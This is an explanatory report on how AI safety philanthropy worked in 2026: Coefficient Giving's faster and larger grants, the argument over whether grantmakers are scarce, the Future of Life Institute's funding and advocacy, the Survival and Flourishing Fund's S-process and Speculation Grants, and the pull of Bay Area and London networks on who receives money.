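In the spring of 2026 two managers, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up grantmaking. Coefficient Giving announced in September that a typical AI safety or biosecurity grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Investigations are shorter, and staff have dropped some steps that caused delays, especially for grants that are clearly good enough.

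Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, leads this part of the organisation. One reason for making grants quickly is that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years. Another is that the staff expect a wave of new donors and want organisations that can use the money well to exist by then. A group needs time to hire and plan, so a dollar today is worth more to it than a dollar in two years. This second reason holds even if AI progress is slower than the staff expect, provided the new donors appear.

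Grants have also become larger. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving had made more grants above $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks that year than in all previous years combined.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and aims to use mathematical theory and careful experiments to give more confidence than current methods do. Resolution was about a month old when it announced the grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Going by the spring guide, a grant this complex would have taken four to six months.

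Coefficient Giving kept some control over the money by committing $108 million outright and making the other $52 million depend on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Even so, the $108 million alone is 27 times the typical maximum of $4 million for a new grantee of the governance call. That call covered a different kind of work, and laboratories need expensive computers, but Coefficient Giving clearly didn't take the usual precaution of starting small and renewing later. Resolution will also regrant a little of the money to outside researchers, so its staff have become small-scale grantmakers too.

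In the other example, Coefficient Giving moved even faster, approving an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematicians to the Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. Its recruiting notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* gave a target of 30 to 100 people by September 2027.

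The Tsimerman grant took twelve days, less time than an applicant to the governance call might have waited for an answer to the first one-hour form. Much of an investigation goes into finding out whether the applicant is any good, which is quicker when the applicant has just won the most famous prize in mathematics. The grant therefore shows that Coefficient Giving can move fast, but it is very little evidence of how long an unknown researcher with an equally good plan would wait.

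Faster approval gives fewer people a chance to notice mistakes, including those that come from friendship. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict of interest policy that many staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from the grants. The reasoning behind the change is roughly that a second approver who knows the field well may catch more errors than three busy executives. It will take a few years to find out whether this is right, because most of the projects have barely started.

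### How much money each person moves

Manifund counts 217 staff at Coefficient Giving, of whom 119 work on grants, including 43 on teams focused on AI. If those 43 commit $1 billion this year, they will average about $23 million each. Muehlhauser told potential recruits in May that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. A first-year grantmaker might therefore move about as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2025 round did.

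That person doesn't need a long career either. Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined straight from university, during graduate school or soon after it, and who "all moved tons of money" within 18 months.

The word "moved" overstates a grantmaker's independence. Someone else has to approve each grant, more senior staff set the strategy, and colleagues often share the work. Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott together recommended the Redwood Research grant, and Catherine Brewer and Muehlhauser recommended the one for Epoch AI. But investigators also choose which groups to consider, and although approvers can reject bad proposals, they can't approve a good one that no investigator has picked up.

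### The argument over whether grantmakers are scarce

Muehlhauser's figures came from a recruitment post whose main claim started an argument that lasted months. Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over the next several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. If Coefficient Giving hired one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually "just sit in an account for another year". It regularly hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds, and it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

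Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and sometimes evaluates applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't see how this could be true, because well-known organisations still needed money. He named five that could use an extra $10 million, among them METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and MATS, which trains researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators who spend a month or two on applications and then give away millions. Alexander argued that if this approach works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

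Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants other funders as well, and their money is scarcer than Coefficient Giving's.
- It could do something useful with more money, but nothing useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- Its plans have grown since its last grant, and staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months.
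- It is waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to start.

Only the last two cases involve a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more people at Coefficient Giving wouldn't help a group that wants a second funder, or one that would be funded only if the standard were lower. Muehlhauser didn't estimate how common each case was, so his answer explains how idle money and underfunded organisations can exist together but doesn't show that staff time is the main cause. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of Alexander's five, most of them within the past year. The question was therefore whether they should have received more.

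Quick evaluation probably works fairly well and slower evaluation somewhat better, a possibility that Alexander's choice between "works" and "harmful" also leaves out. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has evaluated applications for the fund three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that there was no way to investigate every promising application seriously, even after working well beyond the required hours. Rough judgements like these can still do a lot of good if the money would otherwise go unspent. In September 2026 Alexander told readers that billionaires had "most of the obvious things covered", so the gap that prompted the question may have narrowed over the summer.

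Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, extrapolated from an older estimate that about 1,400 people were working full-time on AI safety, and used another estimate of about 50 full-time grantmakers. That is 28 workers per grantmaker, or roughly three organisations of ten people each. He thought one person should be able to handle far more than three grants, especially as many are renewals.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied, in a personal capacity, that 1,400 was probably too low. More people in the field would mean more work per grantmaker, which weakens Abramovitch's point. But the 1,400 also include staff at AI companies and government institutes who never need a grant. If those staff were half the total, the ratio would drop to 14, so the estimate is too rough to support a firm conclusion.

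The more important objection from "cb" was that the ratio counts the wrong people. A grantmaker's job includes bringing in people who would work on AI safety if somebody paid them, as well as advising existing grantees and helping them hire. Abramovitch answered that nearly everyone on Earth might work on AI safety if paid, and that if there was more money than good projects, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects themselves. A surplus of money could therefore be a reason to have fewer grantmakers. The ratio does make it hard to believe that looking after existing organisations requires many more staff, so the case for hiring depends mostly on active grantmaking.

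Aaron Scher, another commenter, argued in July that with plenty of money and few strong applicants, more grantmakers are useful only if they can create good projects that wouldn't otherwise exist. Scher suspected that this was very hard and asked for evidence. Muehlhauser has reported "strong success" and says much of it came from founders outside the team's immediate networks, but hasn't published a list of the projects, their costs and what became of the failures. By early 2025, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, had acknowledged that a shortage of grantmakers had limited technical grants. But Favaloro added that when staff looked for what they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

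Coefficient Giving gets many applicants but lacks ones it considers good enough. According to a rejection email that an unsuccessful applicant posted in June, it received over 1,500 applications for its grantmaking and generalist jobs, though some may have arrived after the deadline moved, and the jobs also covered biosecurity. Muehlhauser defended the high hiring bar by saying that managers' time is also scarce. Several commenters replied that if each missing grantmaker really leaves millions unspent, the organisation should hire more managers or accept slightly weaker candidates. That is a fair reply, though a bad grantmaker can just as easily waste millions.

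A commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly, and to a large extent it then did. In August 2026 alone it committed as much as in the whole previous year, and its staff cannot have grown twelvefold in that time. That month may be unusual, and a few very large grants can account for much of the total. Still, a good part of the bottleneck seems to have been the procedure, which the organisation could change without hiring anyone.

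In September, Coefficient Giving still said that staff time was its main constraint. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, likewise warns that new money might take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. The guide discloses that Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so it is hardly an independent source. In mid-October, Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles.

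## How the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants

Coefficient Giving's staff mostly seek out grantees. The Future of Life Institute usually picks a subject, calls for proposals and asks outside experts to judge them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications all year on a wide range of subjects, and about a dozen part-time evaluators divide the money.

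### Where the Future of Life Institute's money came from

Elon Musk paid for the institute's first research grants in 2015, but most of its wealth came from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The developers of Shiba Inu and other dog-themed cryptocurrencies had sent Buterin large quantities of their tokens as a marketing tactic. During that year's boom, the tokens were worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin suspected a bubble, sold some and gave much of the rest away, according to a summary of his account by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He gave roughly half of the remaining Shiba Inu tokens to Covid relief in India and the other half to the institute.

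The $665 million usually quoted for Buterin's gift is its value on paper. The institute converted it into about $500 million in cash, although Buterin had expected no more than $10 million to $25 million, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. The $500 million is still well above the roughly $336 million that Coefficient Giving had granted for AI safety by the start of 2025. The institute could have become one of the field's largest grantmakers, but it kept part of the gift as an endowment.

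The Future of Life Institute has raised very little since. Its income in 2023 was $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* on InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. In 2024 individual and new donors gave $85,000, while the institute spent $17 million. According to the institute's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, and its endowment covered the gap between income and spending.

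The institute doesn't state there how much is left. At the 2025 rate, $500 million would last almost eleven years, so a large sum probably remains, though this estimate ignores spending before 2024 and any investment gains or losses. The institute can also pay grants from donor-advised funds, so its own accounts may not hold all the money.

The institute takes no money from governments, big technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Buterin has no role in its decisions. In March 2026 he said that he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, because it had moved from a broad range of existential risks to cultural and political campaigning about AI. His gift was unconditional, so his disagreement doesn't affect the institute's budget. Few of Coefficient Giving's grantees could lose their main donor's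 approval with so little risk. However, this independence also means that no donor can stop the institute if it spends the money badly. That responsibility falls on its five directors, including Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original funder.

### Calls, fellowships and reviewers

The Future of Life Institute granted $26.7 million to charities in 2025, which was 58% of its spending. This was nearly four times the $7.08 million in institutional grants mentioned in Manifund's bulletin, and about a thirteenth of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. If all of this money went to AI safety, the institute supplied between 4% and 5% of the field's philanthropic funding that year.

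The Future of Life Institute's grants roughly tripled in a year. The 2024 edition of its *Finances* shows about $8.3 million going to grants, or 49% of a budget that was then much smaller.

The Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* lists its programmes since 2015. The larger calls are below, with sums where the institute has published them.

| Call | Awards | Money |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, 2015 | 37 announced, 34 now listed | About $7 million in all |
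| AGI safety research, 2018 | 10 | – |
| Effects of nuclear war, announced 2022 | 10 | $3 million programme |
| AI for specific global problems, and designs for global AI institutions, 2024 | 16 | $15,000 each |
| Preventing AI from concentrating power | 13 | – |
| Public engagement, 2025 | 14 | $100,000–$500,000 each, up to $5 million in all |
| Religious projects, 2026 | 16 | $30,000–$300,000 each, up to $1.5 million in all |

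The institute also made 38 grants to institutions between 2021 and 2025 outside these calls. The institutional grants and the public engagement call account for at most $12.1 million of the $26.7 million for 2025. The remaining $14.6 million or more must have gone to other calls, fellowships or grants missing from the lists.

The public engagement call shows how the institute reviews applicants it doesn't already know. Applicants had until 4 February 2025 to submit three statements of up to 200 words each, on the project, its likely effect and their track record. The institute promised to tell them by 24 February whether it wanted a full proposal. Those invited to continue had until 17 March to submit up to eight pages and a budget, and the institute planned to decide in June. Outside experts reviewed the applications confidentially at both stages. Successful applicants could ask for up to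 three years of support, but the institute would award only the first year's money at the start, and the rest would depend on progress.

For its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, the Future of Life Institute dropped the preliminary stage and asked for full proposals from the start, but kept the outside reviewers. Proposals were due in February 2026 and decisions in May.

The fellowships were probably more useful to young researchers than the calls. Since 2021 the institute has offered PhD students five years of tuition, $40,000 a year to live on at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. That is at least $210,000 per student in addition to tuition. It also refunded shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes. Postdoctoral researchers received $80,000 a year. In 2024 the institute added a PhD fellowship on how the US and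 China govern AI.

All of these fellowships are now closed. The institute isn't taking PhD applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, according to Manifund, and it has no date for the next postdoctoral call. Someone starting a PhD this year has therefore lost one of the few sources of multi-year funding that don't require a job at an existing AI safety group.

### A funder that also campaigns

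The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI that remains a tool under human control, and against a race to build autonomous systems that outperform people at nearly everything. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, slightly more than on staff. Its views also affect who is likely to get a grant.

In its public engagement call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, the Future of Life Institute referred applicants to its position on AI so that they could check whether they agreed. It also warned that it was unlikely to fund projects that dismissed the risks of powerful AI. The winners include campaigns with trade unions in Germany and Greece, a project to organise parents, and work to make an international moratorium on larger AI systems seem normal. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is working with the group AI and Faith on teaching materials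 for religious communities, received $242,981.

The religious call went further by requiring every proposal to name some "red lines", uses of AI that should never be allowed. Each religious group could choose its own, but a group that saw no need for any would have had trouble applying.

The institutional grants show similar priorities. The largest in 2025 supports research and advocacy at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. The next largest, $1.95 million, went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and tries to influence policy. HITRECORD, a film and television producer, received $1 million to make popular programmes about AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute also supported a "pro-family" AI project, a fellowship for people starting careers in European policy, and a journalism project over which it has no editorial control.

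This mixture is unusual in AI safety funding and attracts people who would be unlikely to apply to a technical research programme. The 16 religious projects include Islamic scholars in Pakistan, a Hindu initiative in India and a network of Christian churches from more than 120 countries. The institute also tries to fund people across the political spectrum. In the religious call, it barred grantees from spending the money on lobbying or political candidates.

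But the projects the Future of Life Institute funds vary much less in what they conclude about AI. Outside reviewers can judge which proposal for organising churches is the most competent, but they have little influence over the institute's decision to fund organising rather than, say, experiments on whether a model is deceiving its users. A researcher who thinks a moratorium would do more harm than good would probably do better to apply elsewhere. Coefficient Giving has preferences too, but the institute at least puts its own in writing, which saves some applicants from spending a month on a proposal it would reject.

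The institute's campaigning also makes its grant total harder to interpret. Some of its funding goes to organisations that collaborate on its own projects. For example, it has paid partners to produce films about autonomous weapons, with its staff closely involved. Another organisation might well count such payments as part of its campaign budget. The $26.7 million total is therefore the most that independent groups with their own plans could have received.

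The Future of Life Institute's largest grants are large enough to fund a small organisation, but its open calls are modest. Its religious programme had at most $1.5 million for all 16 winners, less than Coefficient Giving's average AI safety grant of $1.8 million in 2025.

### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a procedure called the S-process. The "S" stands for simulation, and Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the procedure, according to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. Each evaluator estimates how useful another dollar would be to each applicant, and software works out how each evaluator would allocate a share of the budget. Most funding committees instead discuss an application and then vote on it.

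Each extra dollar is usually less useful to a group than the last. The first $100,000 might pay for the only person who can do the work, while the tenth might pay for a nicer office. An evaluator describes this decline as a curve, which needs at least two numbers: the value of the first dollar, *v*, and the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, *z*. If the curve is a straight line and the group already has *x* dollars from the round, the next dollar is worth *v* × (1 − *x*/*z*).

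Suppose a funder has $600,000 and two evaluators, Maya and Tom. A laboratory, a training school and a policy group apply. Maya loves the laboratory and sees no value in the policy group, while Tom likes the policy group best. Both think the school is fairly good.

| Applicant | Maya: first dollar | Maya: worth nothing at | Tom: first dollar | Tom: worth nothing at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 12 | $600,000 | 4 | $400,000 |
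| School | 6 | $300,000 | 5 | $500,000 |
| Policy group | 0 | – | 9 | $300,000 |

The funder also draws curves for the evaluators, showing how much the funder would value giving Maya or Tom control of another dollar. In this example the funder trusts them equally, so they take turns allocating $100,000 at a time. The real software moves money in much smaller steps. On each turn, the evaluator gives the money to the applicant with the highest current value, given what both evaluators have already allocated.

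| Turn | Evaluator | Laboratory | School | Policy group | Who gets $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya | 12 | 6 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Tom | 3 | 5 | 9 | Policy group |
| 3 | Maya | 10 | 6 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 4 | Tom | 2 | 5 | 6 | Policy group |
| 5 | Maya | 8 | 6 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 6 | Tom | 1 | 5 | 3 | School |

The laboratory receives $300,000, the policy group $200,000 and the school $100,000. The policy group receives more than the school even though Maya thinks the policy group is worthless. If the funder trusted Maya more, she would get more of the turns.

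If the two evaluators' curves were averaged instead, the laboratory's first dollar would be worth 8, the school's 5.5 and the policy group's 4.5, and the value of further funding to each project would fall by 1.5 for every $100,000 it received. Each $100,000 would go to the project with the highest average value at that point, so the laboratory would still get $300,000, but the school would get $200,000 and the policy group $100,000. Averaging favours projects that everyone quite likes over those with one strong supporter, which do better under the turn-by-turn method.

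The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses both human evaluators, whom it calls Recommenders, and a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages their judgements of how valuable further funding for each organisation would be, giving each person equal influence. The 2025 round shows how much the method can matter to an organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was due to receive $1.61 million, of which $1.56 million came from one group of three evaluators and nothing from the synthetic average. FAR AI, a research organisation, was due to receive $919,000, of which $676,000 came from the average.

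The procedure has some practical advantages. Not every evaluator has to study every applicant closely, and an odd but promising idea needs to convince only one evaluator. Evaluators with a conflict of interest can answer questions about a group but can't fund it, though a colleague who likes the group still can. The danger is that a bad idea also needs to convince only one evaluator. The evaluators read one another's notes and argue before settling their curves, which should catch some mistakes, and the funder can change the final amounts.

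Evaluators also have some incentive to let others pay. In the example, Tom thinks the laboratory has some value but doesn't have to give it anything, because Maya funds it first. An evaluator who expected this could understate the value of a shared favourite and save money for a project that mainly they support. If several did so, the shared favourite might get too little. Discussion probably limits this, since a sudden loss of enthusiasm would look odd to the other evaluators.

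Since 2025 some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money has come as matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises money elsewhere. The software gives applicants who accept this condition a higher score, because their grant also brings in outside money. In 2025 about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, including most of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's award. The fund hopes matching will give grantees a wider range of donors. A group with few rich contacts may find it hard to collect its pledge, even if its work is good.

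The evaluators also work to priorities set by the funder. Tallinn's published guidance favours restrictions on AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches, along with constructive uses of AI in areas such as healthcare. The funder decides how much to trust each evaluator and makes the final decision on every grant. The S-process therefore involves more people in judging projects than in deciding what the money is for.

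### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round closed to applicants on 22 April and had three tracks. The organisers planned for six evaluators in the Main Track and three in each of the other two. The Freedom Track was for preventing AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track was for using AI to help people with little power. The published results, after some revisions, recommend 115 grants to 114 organisations, totalling $63.13 million. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, but Dustin Moskovitz supplied nearly half the money in 2026.

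| Source of the recommendation | Estimate before the round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $2–4 million | $31.22 million |
| Main Track | $10–20 million | $13.49 million |
| Fairness Track | $2–4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic average | – | $10.40 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went well over its estimate, as was always likely. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives totals for the fund's rounds from 2019 to 2024, and none fell below the range or figure announced beforehand. The Freedom Track's share of the 2025 round stands out more, because the track had only three evaluators but supplied half of the money. That is around $10 million per evaluator, compared with a little over $2 million for each of the six in the Main Track.

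In 2025, evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track recommended $13.99 million in grants, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. Evaluators in every track could fund any eligible applicant, and many funded applicants outside their track's theme. The track totals therefore mostly reflect how much influence each track's evaluators had, which depended partly on how much the funders trusted them.

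Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the round, admitted on 9 September that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty", delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company had also declined to go ahead with some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. It says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work likely to inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

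Part of the confusion was about a new panel of nine outside organisations. The company asked them to review 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute, and to give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. In early messages, it wrongly said the panel could approve or veto grants, but the panel's advice was not binding. Only four members are public: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The fund's 2025 grantees include all of these except the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The panel may well give good advice, but the company is asking organisations that have received the fund's money to comment on others that want it.

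The fund had promised the results in September, and they came out on the 30th. Three days later the fund withdrew its recommendation to John Wentworth, a researcher to whom it had recommended $258,000 in 2025, because of public statements that it found "objectionable" and "disturbing". Wentworth could keep an earlier emergency grant, but the funders would not pay the rest.

The organisers may have had good reasons in each of these cases, but an applicant who had convinced an evaluator could still lose the money later for reasons that didn't appear in any curve. The S-process combines opinions in a clear and unusually well-explained way, but in 2026 the company and the funders made some of the hardest decisions outside it.

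The fund also makes grants outside these rounds. In 2024 it started an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without asking for applications. The fund's grants that year totalled $41 million, and the two rounds with published totals account for about $24 million of that. The committee may have granted much of the remaining $17 million, and outsiders could not have applied for that part.

For 2026 the fund also opened separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million each. These rounds have their own evaluators, and the organisers hope they will reach groups that earlier rounds missed. Most of this work falls outside AI safety, though the fund is particularly interested in projects on how AI affects the climate and animals.

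### Speculation Grants

A full Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, which is too long for a group that can't pay next month's salaries. The fund therefore also makes Speculation Grants, which any one of about 40 people, called Speculators, can approve alone, according to its *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025). Each Speculator typically has $400,000 to $500,000 to recommend, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Decisions can come within a week but have no deadline, and most groups receive the money within a month of approval.

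A Speculation Grant is an advance on whatever the next round recommends. If a Speculator gives a group *Y* dollars and the round later recommends *Z*, the group receives another *Z* − *Y*. If *Y* was larger, the group receives nothing more but keeps the full advance. In 2025 the Secure AI Project had already been awarded $520,000 this way when the round recommended only $383,000, so it kept the extra $137,000.

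Speculators who choose well get larger budgets. The fund gives the example of a Speculator called Alice, who has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant. The next round's evaluators compare the grant with the most valuable dollar in that round, and decide that the $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 spent at that top rate. Tallinn chooses how much money to put back into the programme, and in this example his choice triples every score. Alice therefore gets $99,000 back, and her budget becomes $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. If the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, she would have had $150,000.

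This is a neat way to reward judgement, but the reward depends on what the next evaluators think. A Speculator who backs a strange project that turns out very well in five years may lose budget in the meantime. Speculators can still back such projects, and some presumably do, but those who do so often will gradually have less to spend.

Five of the nine evaluators who agreed to be named in 2025 were also among the 18 Speculators named on the fund's website that February: Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman, Nell Watson and Bálint Gyevnár. When the fund judges grants that an evaluator made as a Speculator, it leaves out that evaluator's scores. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the same people may still assess an applicant at both stages.

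Even groups that don't need money quickly have reason to seek a Speculation Grant, because receiving one is the only guaranteed way into the main round. More than 95% of the applications that evaluators considered in past rounds had one. That figure excludes applications that never reached the evaluators, so it doesn't show what share of all applicants receive a Speculation Grant. An evaluator can add an application that no Speculator supported, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund says that this is rare. Evaluators must at least skim every application with a Speculation Grant, but they can choose not to evaluate it in detail.

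### How open each funder is to a stranger

Applicants unknown to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can apply at any time of year with a single form, which goes both to the Speculators and into the next round. The fund can support charities in any country except those that the US treats as adversaries, and companies mainly in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. An independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that agrees to receive and manage the money.

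An applicant's main difficulty is getting one of the fund's 40 Speculators interested. Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses the Speculators, and more than half of them don't make their names public. Applicants don't have to know a Speculator, but one with a limited budget and many applications to read will find it easier to back a familiar name. The fund doesn't publish how many successful applicants were strangers to the person who approved them, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

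People with no connection to the Future of Life Institute can apply for its grants without an individual backer if their project is suitable. Its calls for public engagement and religious projects accepted applications from any country, and the institute promised not to penalise imperfect English. Outside reviewers assessed the proposals. This probably gives a church group in Nairobi or a trade union in Athens a fairer chance than having to interest one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators.

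The Future of Life Institute chooses the subjects it funds and doesn't accept unsolicited requests. On 1 November 2026, its only open programme was the Digital Media Accelerator, which pays people to make online content about AI's dangers. An unknown researcher with an idea for making AI systems safer could apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that day, but would have had to wait for a new call to apply to the institute.

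## How far grants depend on Bay Area and London networks

Personal networks influence who gets AI safety money. Coefficient Giving's guidance lists networking among the ways its staff find grantees, and other grantmakers have relied on a colleague's opinion in their published reasons for grants. The size of this influence is hard to judge because many of the field's most capable people live around San Francisco and London, and even a fair funder would send a lot of money there. No funder seems to publish figures showing how much of the concentration reflects where capable people live rather than whom grantmakers know.

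### Why evaluators fall back on people they know

An evaluator with many applications and only a week to read them must judge whether each applicant is competent, honest and likely to finish the project. An evaluator who has worked with the applicant before already knows most of this. Vetting a stranger means reading past work, arranging a call and finding people who can vouch for the applicant, and the answer is still less certain. Recruiting researchers involves much the same vetting. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that an unknown applicant is "literally a random person from the internet", while vetting someone Altair already knows is "just so much easier".

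When evaluators don't know an applicant, they can ask somebody who does. Manifund's regrantors publish their reasoning, which often includes such references. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had very heavily influenced his decision. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a project on how AI systems might cooperate with others they can't communicate with, after several people he trusted praised the team. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought after asking it to apply.

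These are sensible ways to decide, and Becker's grant shows that a network can reach Australia. But a reference only helps an applicant whose work is already known to someone the evaluator trusts. People who share an office or go to the same parties hear about one another's projects without trying, so they have an advantage even if nobody means to exclude others.

Affiliation with a well-known institution can replace a personal reference, because it shows the evaluator that someone else has already done some vetting. Applications to the research training programme MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and according to Transformer it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A place there is therefore good evidence of ability. But someone who only just missed out gets no credential, and a hurried evaluator can't tell them apart from everyone else who didn't get in.

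Most applicants to an open call are neither obviously good nor obviously bad. In July 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai finished giving $1 million to 33 of 581 applications, according to Manifund. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, screened out 143, and did neither for the remaining 347. In a group like that, reviewers could easily choose which applications to reconsider based on whose names they recognise.

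In the Bay Area, professional and private lives also overlap. Transformer's reporter thought it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher there without close friends, colleagues or partners elsewhere in the field. The people interviewed generally thought their peers handled these ties in good faith. Funders also have rules about them. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund once described the usual practice, in which grantmakers always step aside from decisions about a romantic partner, very likely for an employer or housemate, and probably for a close friend. With anyone else they know, they disclose the connection and normally still take part.

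Conflict-of-interest rules can stop a grantmaker from doing a friend a favour, but they do little about the smaller advantage an acquaintance has over a stranger. If grantmakers stepped aside every time they knew an applicant, often nobody who understood the work would be left to assess it.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 equally able people want to work on AI safety. Evaluators know 200 of them, and each of those has a 50% chance of being considered for a grant. Each of the other 800 has a 5% chance.

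- Known people considered: 200 × 0.50 = 100
- Strangers considered: 800 × 0.05 = 40
- Known people's share of everyone considered: 100 ÷ 140 = 71%

People the evaluators know make up a fifth of the total but 71% of the 140 considered. Even if the evaluators judge all 140 fairly, about 71% of the grants will still go to people they knew.

The result depends on the assumption that a known person is ten times as likely to be considered as an unknown one. If known people were five times as likely, they would make up 56% of those considered. If they were twice as likely, they would make up 33%, and with no advantage they would make up 20%, the same as their share of the population.

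Real figures for this advantage are rare. One set comes from a programme that paid organisers of local effective altruism groups in 2018 and 2019. Its lead had already spoken to about half of the applicants, and the programme accepted 70% of those, compared with 50% of the others. That is an advantage of 1.4 times, which would give the known people in the example only 26% of the places. But the figures cover only people who applied, so they leave out the advantage of hearing about a grant early or being asked to apply, as Forethought was. The full advantage is therefore probably larger than 1.4, though there is no good evidence that it is close to ten.

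The imbalance behind the 71% figure is unfair to the 800 strangers, but it doesn't by itself make the grants any worse. If the two groups are equally able, the best 20 of these 140 people should be about as good as the best 20 of any other 140. Over time, though, evaluators who keep returning to the same 200 people will use up the best of them and eventually fund their hundredth choice while overlooking much stronger strangers. This is a bigger worry when a funder is trying to spend quickly, as Coefficient Giving now is.

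People who know each other tend to have read the same things and to hold similar views. A funder that wants a variety of approaches is less likely to find it within one circle, even if everyone in it is excellent.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

Most of the money comes from funders in the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact are all there and account for about 71% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects the main funders to give in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, in London, accounts for another 11%. The concentration in San Francisco also seems to be increasing. BlueDot moved its headquarters there this year and is building a campus for more than 200 people, and all 15 jobs that the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November were in the city.

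These figures don't show where the grants end up, since a funder in San Francisco can pay somebody in Nairobi. Counts of recipients by place are much harder to find. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants by subject rather than location.

Manifund's public list of regrants allows a rough count of grants by location. Its regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The list doesn't record locations, but most of the eight largest projects, which received $1.11 million in total, can be matched to one.

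| Place | Project | Amount | Share of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Forethought | $365,000 | 33% |
| Berkeley | Lightcone Infrastructure; Asterisk's AI blogging fellowship | $205,000 | 18% |
| Sydney | Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 13% |
| Many countries | Apart Research, which trains people online | $115,000 | 10% |
| Not clear from the list | A feature film; AI Digest; the project on cooperation between AI systems | $277,000 | 25% |

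Oxford and Berkeley received at least half of this money, but almost two-thirds of their share went to one group, Forethought, which five regrantors chose separately. Without Forethought, Sydney would have received nearly as much as Berkeley. The smaller grants included $5,000 to a conference in New Zealand for travel, $5,000 to a German AI safety group, and $502 to a researcher travelling from China to a conference.

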